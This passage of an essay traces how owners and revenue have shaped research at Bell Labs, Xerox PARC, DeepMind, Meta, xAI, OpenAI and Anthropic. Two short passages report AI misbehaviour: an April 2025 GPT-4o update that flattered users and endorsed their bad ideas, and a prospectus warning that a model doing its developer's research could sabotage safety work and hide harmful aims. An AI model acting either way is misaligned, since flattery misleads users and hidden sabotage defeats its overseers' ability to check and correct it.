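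By the end of the 1960s that growth was slowing. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley tech innovator PARC celebrates 40th anniversary* describes Xerox as rich but worried that new technologies might undercut its copiers. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* adds that the company was eager to be known for more than copying.

In late 1969 Peter McColough, the head of Xerox, told financial analysts that the company would develop "the architecture of information". *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (IEEE Spectrum, 1985) recounts a legend that he then told his head of research to "start a lab that will find out what I just meant", though the head of research remembered it differently. PARC opened in California in 1970, about 3,000 miles from Xerox's main laboratories in New York state.

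PARC's researchers had generous budgets and few restrictions. In 1973 they completed the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a screen that could show graphics. They linked Altos to each other and to printers through Ethernet, a network that PARC researcher Robert Metcalfe helped invent. Many of the ideas came from outside, including the mouse and an early form of the graphical screen, which a government-funded group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had already developed. PARC hired several of the group's members.

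Xerox did not sell a computer based on this work until it introduced the Star in 1981, partly because corporate executives resisted. Xerox had also bought a computer manufacturer for about $1 billion in 1969 and closed it in 1975, so it no longer had the business that might most naturally have sold the Alto.

Xerox sold the Star much as it sold copiers. Its own sales force sold it to large organisations, as a complete system that did not work with other companies' equipment or software. One workstation cost $16,995, and a system for three users cost more than $100,000. The IBM PC came out the same year as the Star at a fraction of the price, and other companies could make software and parts for it. Steve Jobs had already visited PARC by then, and Apple used many of PARC's ideas in the Lisa and the Macintosh.

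### Why Xerox succeeded with the laser printer

The laser printer originated in Xerox's copier business. In 1967 Gary Starkweather, a physicist at the company's laboratories in New York state, realised that a computer could use a laser to write an image on a copier's drum. Xerox was not interested, according to the Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers*, but PARC was, because its researchers needed a way to print what they saw on their screens. In an account published by Optica, Starkweather recalls that his manager broke company policy by refusing to let him transfer, and that a vice-president overruled the decision. He moved to PARC in January 1971 and built a working printer within a year.

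Xerox began selling the 9700 printer in 1977. It printed two pages a second, and companies used it for bills, statements and insurance policies (Xerox, 2017). It used the copier's drum and toner, and it suited Xerox's existing large customers, sales force and service staff. As with copiers, Xerox earned more when customers printed more pages. Most of those pages came from computers and would never have gone through a copier, so the printer put little of Xerox's existing income at risk. The same sales force sold the Star, but its buyers needed software and compatible equipment from many suppliers, and Xerox was not used to working with them.

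Even within copying, Xerox's pricing limited what it would develop. Xerox charged by the copy, so slow copiers earned less and the company concentrated on fast ones. Japanese companies then took the market for small, slow machines. An owner may reject even a product close to its main business if it makes money in a different way.

Defenders of Xerox argue that the laser printer alone justified PARC. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, quoted on the engineering history site ETHW, wrote that the printer paid for every other PARC project "many times over". He also argued that Xerox would not have seen the printer's value unless its researchers had been inventing the personal computer. Arora and Belenzon agree that Xerox recovered its investment, at least for a time.

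The argument is probably right but incomplete. The Computer History Museum and the Los Angeles Times both put the printer's earnings in the billions, although neither separates profit from revenue or compares the figure with PARC's costs. The argument does not rebut the complaint that Xerox could have earned much more from PARC's other work. It also credits PARC with a machine that a copier engineer had conceived before PARC existed, though PARC gave him the freedom to build it.

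### The companies that left Xerox

Chesbrough counted 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's research centres in the two decades from 1979. He included a new company only if it used technology that Xerox had worked on for at least a year and employed at least one researcher who left Xerox with the technology. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom examined six of the 35 in detail.

| Company | Technology from Xerox | How it earned money in the end | Result |
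|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet | Sold add-on cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers | Worth about $17bn in June 2000 |
| Adobe | Language for describing printed pages | Licensed software and fonts to makers of printers and computers | Worth over $15bn in June 2000 |
| SynOptics | Faster Ethernet | Sold equipment that ran on wiring customers already had | Succeeded |
| Documentum | Document management | Sold software that ran on customers' existing machines | Worth $323m after its first day of trading in 1996 |
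| Metaphor | Database searches for non-programmers | Sold complete systems through its own sales force, as Xerox did | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboard | Sold complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

The four successful companies ended up with business models that differed from Xerox's, while the two failures stayed close to Xerox's model. Adobe's founders had argued inside Xerox for more than a year that their page language should become an open standard, but the head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think he may have been at least partly right, because the language was worth far more to a company that supplied every printer maker than to one that sold its own printers. Even Adobe's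 founders at first planned to sell complete publishing systems, until Steve Jobs persuaded them to license the software.

Xerox was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe. This comparison exaggerates what Xerox lost, because technology shares were still close to their peak and 3Com still owned most of Palm, a maker of hand-held computers that was unrelated to PARC and probably accounted for much of 3Com's value. Xerox also could not have gained all of this value by keeping the researchers. 3Com grew by selling products that used a standard shared by many companies, and Xerox had licensed its Ethernet patents to Metcalfe for $1,000 partly to encourage other manufacturers to adopt that standard.

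Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six companies to illustrate their argument and don't claim that they represent the other 29. Some of the 29 may have changed their business and failed anyway. Documentum relied heavily on Xerox's sales force, and Xerox kept more than 30% of Documentum's shares, a stake worth about $100 million when Documentum went public. An owner can profit from research that doesn't suit its own business if it lets the researchers leave and keeps a stake.

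### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both histories support the view that a rich owner can pay for years of research that no customer has asked for. They also suggest that the freedom to choose such research depends on the owner's hold on its main market. AT&T had a legal near-monopoly, and patents protected Xerox until a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in the 1970s forced it to license them. Google has a strong position in search but no such protection against competition from chatbots.

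Neither AT&T nor Xerox was racing several rich rivals towards a single technology. Xerox missed a new market by waiting eight years to sell a computer like the Alto, but a search company that waited that long to release a chatbot could lose its main market. These delays are therefore weak evidence of how long an owner would hold back a general model today. PARC's experience may be a better guide to which uses of a model an owner will develop well. A model that improves search advertising or brings in cloud customers fits the way Google already earns money, as the laser printer did at Xerox. A product that answers questions without showing advertisements fits less well, even though it does much the same job as search.

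The sums were also much smaller relative to the owner's income. AT&T could sustain the Bell group's spending of 2% to 3% of revenue through decades of uncertain results. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 40% of its revenue. Much of that serves cloud customers and other products, but a mistake on this scale would be far harder to absorb than a failed project at Bell Labs.

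The histories offer almost no evidence about safety, because nobody at either laboratory thought that a transistor or a printer might cause a catastrophe. The nearest parallel is AT&T's claim that other companies' devices could harm the telephone service. AT&T made this claim even about the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing, and a federal court rejected it in 1956. AT&T's engineers had real reasons to worry about faulty equipment on a shared network, but banning other companies' devices also protected Western Electric's sales.

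## Histories of AI laboratories owned by larger companies

Google, Meta and SpaceX have not required their AI laboratories to earn money quickly. They have also steered the research towards their own products, and replaced leaders or moved teams when their plans changed. Unlike AT&T and Xerox, they have come to regard one research project as essential to the whole company, so their laboratories have received more funding but lost independence.

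### Why DeepMind's founders sold

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis announcing that ambition at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010, more than three years before the sale to Google. Google's ownership can therefore explain how DeepMind could afford to keep working on AGI, but not why it chose the problem.

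DeepMind had nothing to sell and depended on investors. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, recounts that Peter Thiel invested in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Phillips writes in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* that venture capital investors broke their funding promises shortly before the sale. Phillips writes investment commentary, and the review's account of a more gradual loss of funding may be closer to the truth, but in both accounts the founders could not raise enough for the research they wanted to do.

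Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million and agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but also disliked spending time raising money. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, warned him about corporate control of AGI and proposed an alternative involving Tesla and SpaceX. According to Phillips, Hassabis declined because Musk could not guarantee as much compute as Google could.

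### Games, proteins and work for Google

For several years Google let DeepMind work on problems with little obvious commercial value. Its researchers liked games because a program can play millions of times and the score shows whether it is improving. In March 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. They then built AlphaFold to predict protein shapes, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. A published conversation between Manyika and Hassabis presents AlphaFold as the first proof of what Hassabis hoped AI could do. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold in 2024.

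DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for free in 2021, which a company that depended on sales would have found harder to justify. Later that year, Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs to apply the same methods to drug discovery. This fits Nelson's argument about owners with many interests, although a new drug business can take many years to become profitable.

DeepMind also worked on Google's products during these years. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* lists WaveNet, a system for generating speech, and features for Android phones. As with the telephone business at Bell Labs, this work occupied part of the laboratory but did not determine its main projects. Google could still take teams from DeepMind, and in November 2018 it announced that it would absorb the health group, which had built an app for British hospitals.

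*Book review* says that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models improve with scale, and fell behind for a while. DeepMind had no paying customers who could have shown it that language models were useful, but OpenAI was already training larger language models before it sold access to any of them, so the difference probably lay in the researchers' judgment.

### What the British accounts show

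DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought, still publishes accounts. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that its turnover rose from £265.5 million in 2019 to £826.2 million in 2020, when it made its first profit. In 2019 its staff alone had cost £473 million, about 1.8 times its turnover. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the rise in turnover. It sold nothing directly to consumers and had announced no deals with outside companies, so some observers suspected "creative accounting". Most likely, Alphabet decided to pay it more.

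DeepMind's turnover reached £1,527 million in 2023 and then fell by 13% to £1,325 million in 2024, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. All of it came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research and development. DeepMind's administrative expenses fell by even more, mainly because other Alphabet companies charged it less, and its profit rose from £113 million to £174 million. The lower turnover therefore does not mean that Google was losing interest. Neither turnover nor profit measures what the research is worth, because Alphabet sets both the fee and many of the charges.

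The accounts are better evidence of how fully DeepMind depends on its owner. Other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for it, and neither of its two directors is a founder. Google also gave the directors a written assurance that it would support the company for at least twelve months from July 2025. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries, and this one does not suggest that Google plans to stop paying after a year. But it is the only promise of future money in the directors' report, and the period it guarantees is very short for a laboratory whose founders planned decades ahead.

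### The attempt to leave Google

Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards the founders' plan to make DeepMind independent again, according to Axios. The pledge would have covered less than two years of DeepMind's staff costs at their 2019 level, before any spending on computers. Even if Google had agreed to the plan, an independent DeepMind would soon have needed another rich backer or something to sell.

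DeepMind's founders wanted control over what they built at least as much as they wanted freedom to choose their research. They argued that DeepMind should have the same legal structure as a non-profit, so that no single company would own powerful AI. Google rejected the plan, as the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. Analytics India Magazine, drawing on that report, says the negotiations lasted two years, while Mallaby says three. The two figures may cover different stages.

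Hassabis also secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with Jim Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune from computerised trading, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). A successful fund might have given DeepMind a source of income like DeepSeek's. But the profits would have belonged to Alphabet, which could have spent them on something else.

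### The merger and the turn to Gemini

On 20 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, promised research breakthroughs and new products. Google had refused to let DeepMind become independent two years earlier, and it now made the laboratory responsible for the model on which its other products would depend.

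TBPN Digest reports that after the merger, Hassabis brought in "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video game industry, and moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals. Gemini researchers had to improve parts of a common system and could less easily pursue separate questions than before. The change seems to have worked, because Gemini overtook OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years.

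DeepMind's accounts reflect the new direction. In 2022 DeepMind gave its mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". By 2024 the mission was to build AI responsibly, benefit humanity and "improve billions of people's lives", with no mention of science. The new wording is weak evidence by itself. The company's academic donations and sponsorships also fell, from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, though they were always a tiny part of its spending. In the same accounts, DeepMind states that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company", which may be true of the legal entity but hardly of the laboratory.

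Google then moved the laboratory and its products closer together. In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai announced further changes to make the company faster. Later that year the team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind, which Pichai said would "enable fast deployment of our new models", according to The Digital Insider's *Google announces restructuring to accelerate AI initiatives*. This gave Hassabis more power inside Google but also made him responsible for a consumer product. In June 2025 Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, in charge of AI-powered product development across Google. Kavukcuoglu would report directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

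By early 2026 Hassabis was calling DeepMind the "engine room" of Google, according to 肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, a Chinese commentary on the company's AI division. DeepMind built models for the rest of the company to use, and the company's needs affected which models it finished first. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, before a larger one that could compete with Anthropic's best. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* attributes this order to Google's wish for models it can afford to run in products with billions of users. A company that sells a powerful model to a smaller number of businesses can charge each enough to cover a much higher running cost.

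### Pressure without a need for revenue

Hassabis told Axios in January 2026 that he felt no "immediate pressure." This is believable for advertising and similar revenue, because Google had other income and Gemini's revenue did not have to cover its training. But the decision on advertising was never his alone, and in May Google announced new tests of advertisements in chatbots.

Google DeepMind could not work at its own pace, and the remark is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June launch date and was well behind schedule by August. On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu took over the daily work without the title of chief executive. He is responsible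 for Gemini, "Frontier AI research" and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2026), so he decides how much exploratory research to do and must also deliver the next product.

Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the larger questions. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle moved power back to Google's headquarters in California. Both accounts may be accurate. Kavukcuoglu had already supervised Gemini for more than a year, and a Google spokesperson said he would now have the final say on major decisions, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting.

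According to the same reporting, Google Cloud and Google DeepMind compete for TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Google Cloud can rent them to customers, including Anthropic, and the laboratory needs them for research and training. This is an internal capital market in which head office divides chips as well as money. Cloud executives expected less conflict once Kavukcuoglu was in charge. Meanwhile, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was pressing the company's leading AI staff to work only on Gemini, and wanted more resources for models that help improve themselves.

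Seven people who knew about the work on Gemini said Google wanted to concentrate its efforts to regain the lead in AI. For a researcher working on something else, this could have much the same effect as a budget cut. Scharfstein and Stein's theory concerns how much money each division receives, but at Google DeepMind, how freely researchers can spend it may matter more.

Several senior people left Google, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who started Discovery Loop with three colleagues to automate research in science and engineering. Dean said that outside a public company they could make decisions that did not serve its purely financial interests. 肖 argues that Google DeepMind was able to do such research but perhaps no longer had room for it. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and supplies its compute, so it may still profit from work it did not keep in-house, as Xerox did with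 Documentum.

These departures are weaker evidence against owners than they first appear. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI, and Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Both companies depend on selling models, so Shazeer and Jumper probably did not move to escape commercial pressure. Fortune (2026) also describes a bitter internal dispute over defence contracts, which was unrelated to researchers' freedom to choose their problems.

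### Meta

Facebook, as Meta was then called, founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in December 2013. It hired Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, to lead it and let him keep his professorship at New York University. FAIR was meant to advance AI in general, and its researchers published openly and worked on subjects from translation to proteins. They also developed PyTorch, a free software library that became a standard tool for AI research, including at competing laboratories. Facebook funded FAIR from its advertising income, so the laboratory did not have to sell anything.

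Meta moved its AI laboratory, FAIR, several times as the company's interests changed. In June 2022, when Mark Zuckerberg was committed to virtual reality, Meta put FAIR inside Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta created a separate group for generative AI products. In 2023 it disbanded a team of about a dozen researchers who had built a model for predicting protein structures, as the Financial Times reported that August. Google had kept its protein researchers through years without income from their work. Both companies lived on advertising but made opposite choices about similar research, so having a rich owner does not mean the same thing for every laboratory.

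In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta aimed to build general intelligence and moved FAIR closer to the product group. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg responded by reorganising Meta's AI teams. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation that included FAIR, the product teams and a small group for the most advanced models.

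In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute and had "the capital from our business to do this". Few developers without such a business could have started again on that scale after a poor release. But FAIR's researchers did not share equally in the new money. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across Meta Superintelligence Labs, including some at FAIR, but spared the group working on its most advanced models. In November LeCun, who had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, announced that he would leave to start a company based on a different approach.

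In January 2026 Meta cut roughly 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, the virtual reality division that had housed FAIR less than four years earlier. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so outside shareholders could not have made him drop virtual reality sooner and cannot make him drop AI now. His control protects his current project from impatient investors, but it doesn't protect researchers whose work falls outside that project, however healthy the advertising business is.

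### Tesla, xAI and SpaceX

Tesla's AI research grew out of its work on cars. In 2015 the company introduced Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, which had to recognise roads, vehicles and people in camera images and react within a fraction of a second, using a small computer inside the car. Tesla trained the software on video from its cars. In August 2021 Elon Musk announced a humanoid robot, later called Optimus, and argued that Tesla was already making robots on wheels and could use much of the same technology in a humanoid robot.

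Tesla's cars clearly determined which problems its AI researchers worked on. They spent years on vision and control, which also matter for general AI, but did not develop a leading language model. When Tesla added a conversational assistant to its cars in July 2025, it used Grok, from Elon Musk's separate company xAI.

Musk repeatedly considered using his businesses to support a general laboratory. Besides his proposal to DeepMind before its 2014 sale, he endorsed an email in February 2018, since published by OpenAI, suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI did not join Tesla, and Musk left its board that month. He announced xAI in July 2023. In January 2024 he said he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes, so his reasons for keeping the companies separate included control as well as research.

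Chips moved between the companies in ways that independent owners would probably not have allowed. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing emails from the chipmaker Nvidia, that Musk had redirected 12,000 processors meant for Tesla to X, his social network, which was working closely with xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them. If he was right, the decision put to use processors that would have sat idle, as Stein's theory would predict. Some Tesla shareholders sued him over xAI that month, alleging that he had taken talent and resources from Tesla.

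Musk also changed his mind about Tesla's own projects. In August 2025 he disbanded the team building Dojo, a computer for training driving software, and called its design a dead end. In January 2026 he said Tesla would resume work on a later version.

At first xAI raised most of its money from outside investors. In March 2025 it took over X, which gave it a place to offer Grok and income from advertising and subscriptions, but also about $12 billion of debt. SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion that summer, and Tesla disclosed an investment of about the same size in January 2026. SpaceX then bought xAI in February. Musk founded xAI to build general models and brought in these businesses to support it afterwards, so their earlier profits explain little about why the work began.

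Musk justified the purchase partly by the prospect of putting data centres in orbit. Solar power is plentiful there, and SpaceX could launch the equipment. SpaceX also leases computing capacity to Anthropic, which can make commercial sense even if it leaves fewer chips for developing Grok. A laboratory funded only by Grok's sales might have needed to lease out capacity too, but SpaceX's management can do so without considering whether it would help Grok's researchers.

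### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, and both have supported outside laboratories while developing their own models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and much more later. OpenAI received money and compute years before its sales could have paid for them, and Microsoft gained a large cloud customer and models for its own software.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also prevented it from pursuing AGI independently. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. He announced a team to work on superintelligence only after the two companies revised their contract in October 2025. Microsoft had the money for such a team much earlier, but had chosen to buy access to OpenAI's work.

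Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and later doubled it. The company had put Rohit Prasad, the scientist behind its voice assistant Alexa, in charge of its own general models, and it introduced the Nova family of models in December 2024. A year later, Amazon announced that Prasad was leaving and placed the model group under Peter DeSantis, a cloud executive who would also oversee Amazon's chips. The move suggests that Amazon increasingly saw its models as part of its cloud business.

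Amazon's cloud customers can use Claude or Amazon's own model, Nova, and Amazon earns money from either. It therefore has less need than Google to build the best model itself, which takes some pressure off its researchers. The arrangement also makes them easier to replace, since Amazon could cut their budget and still have a leading model to sell.

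## Histories of companies that sell general models

OpenAI and Anthropic began as research groups with no product, so at first customers did not influence their research. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledged donations but collected far less. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Its researchers used the money to teach programs to play video games, train a robot hand and build the first GPT language models. They soon wanted to run experiments that no donor would pay for.

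### OpenAI before it had customers

OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on compute and staff, so in March 2019 it announced a new company that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the original nonprofit, which kept control. Investors had to sign a statement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

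OpenAI also wrote that it would work "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to decide how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. TechCrunch commented that people would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI. Microsoft then made its first investment in July. Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that OpenAI's founders had set it up less than four years earlier to keep large corporations from controlling the technology.

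OpenAI's policy against commercial products lasted 15 months. In June 2020 it opened an interface that let other companies send text to its GPT-3 model and receive the model's reply, and it began charging that October. OpenAI said products were one way to make sure it had enough funding. It therefore began selling models because it needed money for research, before customers had any influence on that research.

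OpenAI closed its robotics team, best known for a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, in the same month that it began charging for access to its models. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, later said that robots produced too little training data, and that a company with a different mission might have continued the work. Income from customers can hardly have prompted the closure, since access was still in a limited trial. A shortage of money may still have mattered, because experiments with robots are slow and expensive.

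### How users changed OpenAI's work

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, shows customers' influence more clearly. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests that customers had sent through OpenAI's interface, while classification and question answering, which academic tests favoured, made up only about 18%. The researchers paid people to write and rank answers to such requests, and trained GPT-3 to produce the kind of answer people preferred. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The training method came partly from earlier safety research, so in this case safety researchers wanted the same thing as customers and salespeople.

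OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, as a free "research preview" in November 2022, and offered a $20 monthly subscription the following February. Millions of people could now show the company which answers they liked, though these were not always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was wrong.

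Altman declared a "code red" in early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to the Wall Street Journal, he told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse. Several of these projects were meant to bring in money, so he was putting the defense of ChatGPT's lead in users ahead of raising income that month. Later sales and fundraising both depended on that lead.

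OpenAI has also added and dropped projects as its need for money grew. When people criticised Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, Altman replied that almost all of the company's research effort still went to AGI and that some income would help pay for compute. In March 2026, about six months after Sora's launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Executives were telling staff at the time to focus on coding and business customers. In 2024 about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers. By November 2026 most of it came from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman (quoted in Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

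### Advertising

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort". In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements with American users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription. The company said that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that the income would let more people use ChatGPT without paying much. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned over the decision, argued that people had told ChatGPT their most private thoughts and that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit them.

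Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of Claude and mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses.

Advertising also weakens the connection between income and research. A business may pay more for a model that can do harder work, but an advertiser pays to reach people. A harder question usually costs more to answer without earning more from the advertisement beside it. A company that relied on advertising would therefore have reason to develop cheap models that people enjoy using often. Google made a similar choice when it introduced a fast, cheap Gemini model before a larger one. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, so it has probably had little effect on the company's main research.

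### How investors changed OpenAI's structure

By the end of 2024 OpenAI again needed more capital than it had expected, and it wrote that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity". They had some power to insist on it, because those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could also cut a planned $40 billion round to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

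OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after long negotiations with two state attorneys general. As OpenAI explains in *Our structure*, the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Critics objected that the nonprofit had given up its claim to all returns above the cap. OpenAI replied that the Foundation now owned a very valuable stake. But owning shares in a company that needs to keep raising money also gives the Foundation a reason to care about the share price.

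OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public. In September 2026 Altman ruled out doing so that year, citing the company's work on safety and alignment and calling it an "ill-advised moment" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had already mentioned reports in July of a delay until 2027. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

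OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

### Anthropic's case for selling models

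Brookhart and colleagues point out that almost nobody was making money from language models when Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic in early 2021. Anthropic raised $124 million that May and said it would focus on research, with commercial opportunities "down the road". It did not release Claude to the public until 2023.

Anthropic set out most of its founders' case for selling models in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The founders expect someone to build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part. They think some of the most serious safety problems will appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study the problems. Training such models costs more than donors will give, so a developer focused on safety needs investors and customers. Commercial success should also make other developers and governments take its safety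 practices more seriously.

Critics answer that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, so Anthropic helps create the race it says it must join. They also complain that the argument sets no point at which the company should stop, because each model needs a more expensive successor. Anthropic replies that its withdrawal would leave the field to developers who care less about safety. That reply is plausible if Anthropic really behaves differently, but a company under enough commercial pressure could keep making it after the difference had disappeared.

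Anthropic's founders probably believe their argument. A commentary that Molly White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* suggests that this conviction lets the company excuse one controversial decision after another. It also describes OpenAI as "at war with itself" after the research laboratory became responsible for a popular product, ChatGPT. Anthropic may have avoided some of that conflict by choosing customers whose needs were closer to those of its researchers.

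Those customers are mostly businesses. By the third quarter of 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. Brookhart and colleagues link its commercial success to Claude Code, a programming tool that began as an internal project. Through 2025, Anthropic offered no image or video generator, although OpenAI and Google did.

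### Using Claude to build the next Claude

Anthropic sells models that can program and also uses them for research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or having models do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A software company that buys Claude Code therefore helps fund improvements in programming ability, which Anthropic hopes will also speed up its own research.

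Anthropic is the best example of customers rewarding general research, and also of why that may be dangerous. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with harmful aims could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure whether models have such aims, because they are getting better at concealing them. Customers might never notice, since a model could write excellent software for them while doing harm inside the company.

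Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Anthropic gives up nothing by making a conditional offer until others accept it. But if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers and might do little to slow the field.

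### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has turned down some income. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Its annualized revenue was about $5 billion at the time. In February 2026 it refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

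The military contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost much more. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. But Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store during the dispute, so the refusal also won Anthropic some customers. These cases show that Anthropic will refuse particular uses and buyers even when doing so costs it money, but it has not yet had to choose between its principles and most of its revenue.

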